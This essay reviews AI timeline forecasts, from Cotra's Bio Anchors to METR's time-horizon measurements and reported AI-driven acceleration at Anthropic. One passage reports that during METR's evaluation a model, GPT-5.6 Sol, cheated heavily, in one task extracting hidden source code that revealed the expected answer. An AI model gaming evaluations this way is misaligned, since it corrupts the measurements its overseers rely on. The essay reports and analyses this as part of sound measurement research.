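A weighted average of the anchors gave an even chance of transformative AI by about 2052. In 2022 Cotra brought her own estimate forward to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) explains why 2052 now looks too late, using John Crox's comparison of the growth rates in the forecast with those Epoch AI later measured.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
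|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Both together ("effective compute") | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

About three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had relied mainly on a single study of image recognition, by Hernandez and Tom Brown, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, at 30% per year or a halving every 32 months, because nobody could test improvements on a system that didn't exist yet.

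She wrote that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the forecast. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the remark at the time and complained that she had spent her effort on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher, pointed out that she had used single values for such rates where she should have used ranges, which made the forecast look too certain. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

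The biology mattered less than the growth rates. Suppose that transformative AI needs a trillion times more effective compute than GPT-3, the same increase as in Kokotajlo's thought experiment. Starting from 2020, that would take 22 years at 3.6-fold growth per year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. At the faster rate, a tenfold error in the compute requirement would move the date by only about a year.

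In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of the model that included AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox found that the model gives 2030 with the measured growth rates. Nobody can check that date yet, so it doesn't vindicate the model. The measured rate is also uncertain. If efficiency grew 2.1-fold per year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, the trillionfold increase would take 14 years instead of 12.

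### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, thought better numbers wouldn't make the method reliable. In a December 2021 essay, he argued that brains and computer programs use resources so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected researchers to discover better methods long before brute force worked, so he thought human-level AI would arrive before the 2050s.

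Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting a rough outer limit than for picking a year. If brute force alone would probably work by some date, better methods could only make that date earlier. This is a reasonable use of the estimate, but people mostly quoted the median.

Alexander defends more of the original method. He argues that AI progress since 2020 has come mainly from compute and steady efficiency gains, much as Cotra assumed, and that the new kind of method Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. He adds that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the result.

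The point about cancelling is weak because two bad guesses can average out to a sensible number by luck, and Alexander admits this may have happened. Reasoning models also fit Yudkowsky's description better than Alexander acknowledges. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute, so a new method changed what a given amount of compute could achieve. But reasoning models are still transformers, and their developers still improve them by using more compute. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of Cotra's error and largely right about its cause. His stronger claim, that such calculations are worthless, is harder to defend because correcting one poorly researched number would have removed most of the error in the growth rate.

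### Suleyman's case for compute

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads AI development at Microsoft, is much more confident about extrapolation. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026), he calls the growth of compute the core driver of AI and says everything else in the field follows from it. He calculates that the training compute of leading models has grown a trillionfold since 2010, from 10^14 operations to more than 10^26.

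The world has already been through one increase as large as Kokotajlo's, although it started from only 10^14 operations, which a petaflop machine could do in a tenth of a second. Methods and data also improved over the 15 years it took.

Suleyman gives good evidence for the early steps of the forecast. Nvidia's best chips became seven times faster between 2020 and 2024, and the rate at which they read memory quadrupled. In 2020, eight chips needed 167 minutes to train BERT, a language model from 2018. Eight newer ones need 3.4 minutes. But training the same model faster shows only that chips have improved. The essay has hardly any measurements of whether models trained on the better chips do more useful work.

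He predicts another thousandfold increase in effective compute by the end of 2028, which he thinks will produce agents able to carry out projects lasting months. From April 2026, this would require growth of about 13-fold per year, slightly faster than the 10.7-fold that Epoch AI measured. He also thinks companies could plausibly be adding 200 gigawatts of computing per year by 2030. That is about nine times the roughly 22 gigawatts that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw if they used as much power as those in OpenAI's data centres.

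Suleyman accepts that energy is a constraint but answers that solar power and batteries have become far cheaper. That helps with the price of electricity, but companies also need land, transformers and grid connections, which take years to arrange. He works for a company that sells computing power, so he also has an interest in the conclusion.

### Compute, test scores and time horizons since 2024

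Two measures of capability have risen along with compute in recent years. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, as the scale by Ho and colleagues does. According to Epoch AI, the best score was about 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). That is about 14 points per year, and the index has risen nearly twice as fast since spring 2024 as before.

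The other measure is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's early results imply a β of roughly 0.86. At that value, a model with a ten-hour horizon would complete half of ten-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks. If the curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99% only on tasks of about three minutes or less.

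A model with a 50% success rate may succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies would therefore help mainly with the tasks that had mixed results.

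In its first paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with more tasks and got the same figure for the whole period, but a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

### Did compute cause the growth?

Compute, spending on data, the number of AI researchers and the quality of methods have all grown quickly at once, so almost any of them would line up with the rise in time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to get further with a model of cause and effect. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves through experiments, which themselves need compute. From the steady growth of both compute and the horizon up to 2025, they derive:

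growth of horizon = c × growth of compute

The constant c covers both larger training runs and better methods found by experiment. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon.

One test of the model compared open-weight language models from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but share a training method. Across four orders of magnitude, a straight line between the logarithms of compute and horizon explained 91% of the variation. Correcting for how efficiently each model used its training compute raised this to 95%. This supports a causal role for compute better than the fact that compute and horizons have both risen over time. But the test covered only two families, most of the horizons were estimated from other tests, and the line may flatten at the highest levels of compute.

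Recent evidence from Anthropic fits the model less well. In November 2026, after an 11-week investigation, METR reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the discovery of better methods is limited by experiments rather than researchers' labour, but that assumption no longer holds if AI labour doubled the pace of progress.

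Compute could still be responsible in another way, because AI systems that do research run on inference compute, which Whitfill and colleagues didn't count. Outsiders can't easily check either explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it could be read in more than one way.

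### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. A model that solves nearly every task in a set has a longer horizon than the set can measure. The January 2026 set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them; the other times were estimates. Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon was 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729 minutes.

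The measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half, although neither model had changed.

Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people can inflate the measured time horizons of the best models. If a task really takes three hours but METR lists it as twelve, a model that finishes it seems to have a longer horizon than it does. In March 2026 METR estimated that correcting such errors might cut the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out no change or a cut as large as 60%.

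Cheating also complicates measurement. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

METR has since added much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays METR's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In the METR update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

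### From test scores to useful work

A long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't carry over to all work. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) says that horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than horizons for software tasks. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a program that can check the result, and its testers knew little about each project beforehand. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours, rather than to what someone who already knows the work could do.

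The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's data allow a rough comparison between how models perform on tests and at work. On METR's curve, with the same β as before, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 84% of six-hour tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of their four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. The gap is large, and it is in the kind of work these models should do best. Its exact size is uncertain because OpenAI's researchers may have chosen harder tasks and estimated their length differently.

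Naam, who used computational chemistry to argue for slow progress in 2014, now bases a similar argument on such data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he accepts that current systems are impressive but says that charts like METR's badly exaggerate what these systems can do at work. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than implied by either METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

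The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws the opposite conclusion from the same autumn's evidence. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the doubled pace at Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) Both can be right about their own data, since Naam looks at tasks that agents finish reliably and Mowshowitz looks at how fast new models improve. Naam's figures matter more to an owner who wants a million agents to work unsupervised, because those agents would have to be reliable.

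### What if compute grows more slowly?

Training compute can't keep growing 3.6-fold per year for long. If the compute that a dollar buys grows by 49% per year, spending has to grow about 2.4-fold per year to keep that pace. Suleyman writes of computing clusters that cost $100 billion and draw 10 gigawatts. If the compute in one such cluster grew 3.6-fold per year, the cluster would cost $8 trillion after five years, more than a quarter of American economic output. With chips becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, it would draw over 400 gigawatts after four years, close to the average electricity use of the United States.

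Developers can delay these limits by running their chips for longer or by using numbers with fewer bits, but neither can go on indefinitely. Memory may become a limit sooner, since manufacturers can't yet meet demand for it.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending plans to estimate the effect of a slowdown in compute growth. In those plans, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the remaining doublings in task length fall in the slow period. If spending stopped growing and only chips improved, the doubling time in their model would rise from seven months to about 22.

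These dates already look too cautious. If models could complete week-long tasks in November 2026 and the length of the tasks they could complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be able to complete month-long tasks in the middle of 2027, before the assumed slowdown begins.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute and became expensive to increase. Horizons had recently been growing about tenfold per year, compared with threefold before 2024. The slowdown hadn't shown up in METR's figures by November 2026, when horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold per year.

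### Errors in both directions

Forecasters have overestimated growth when they extended a short, steep stretch of it, as with the 3.4-month doubling. They have underestimated it when they added caution to a trend that was already too low, as Cotra did. Underestimates have been common lately. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

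The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. In spring 2026, it found that they expected even slower progress. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute reported that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.
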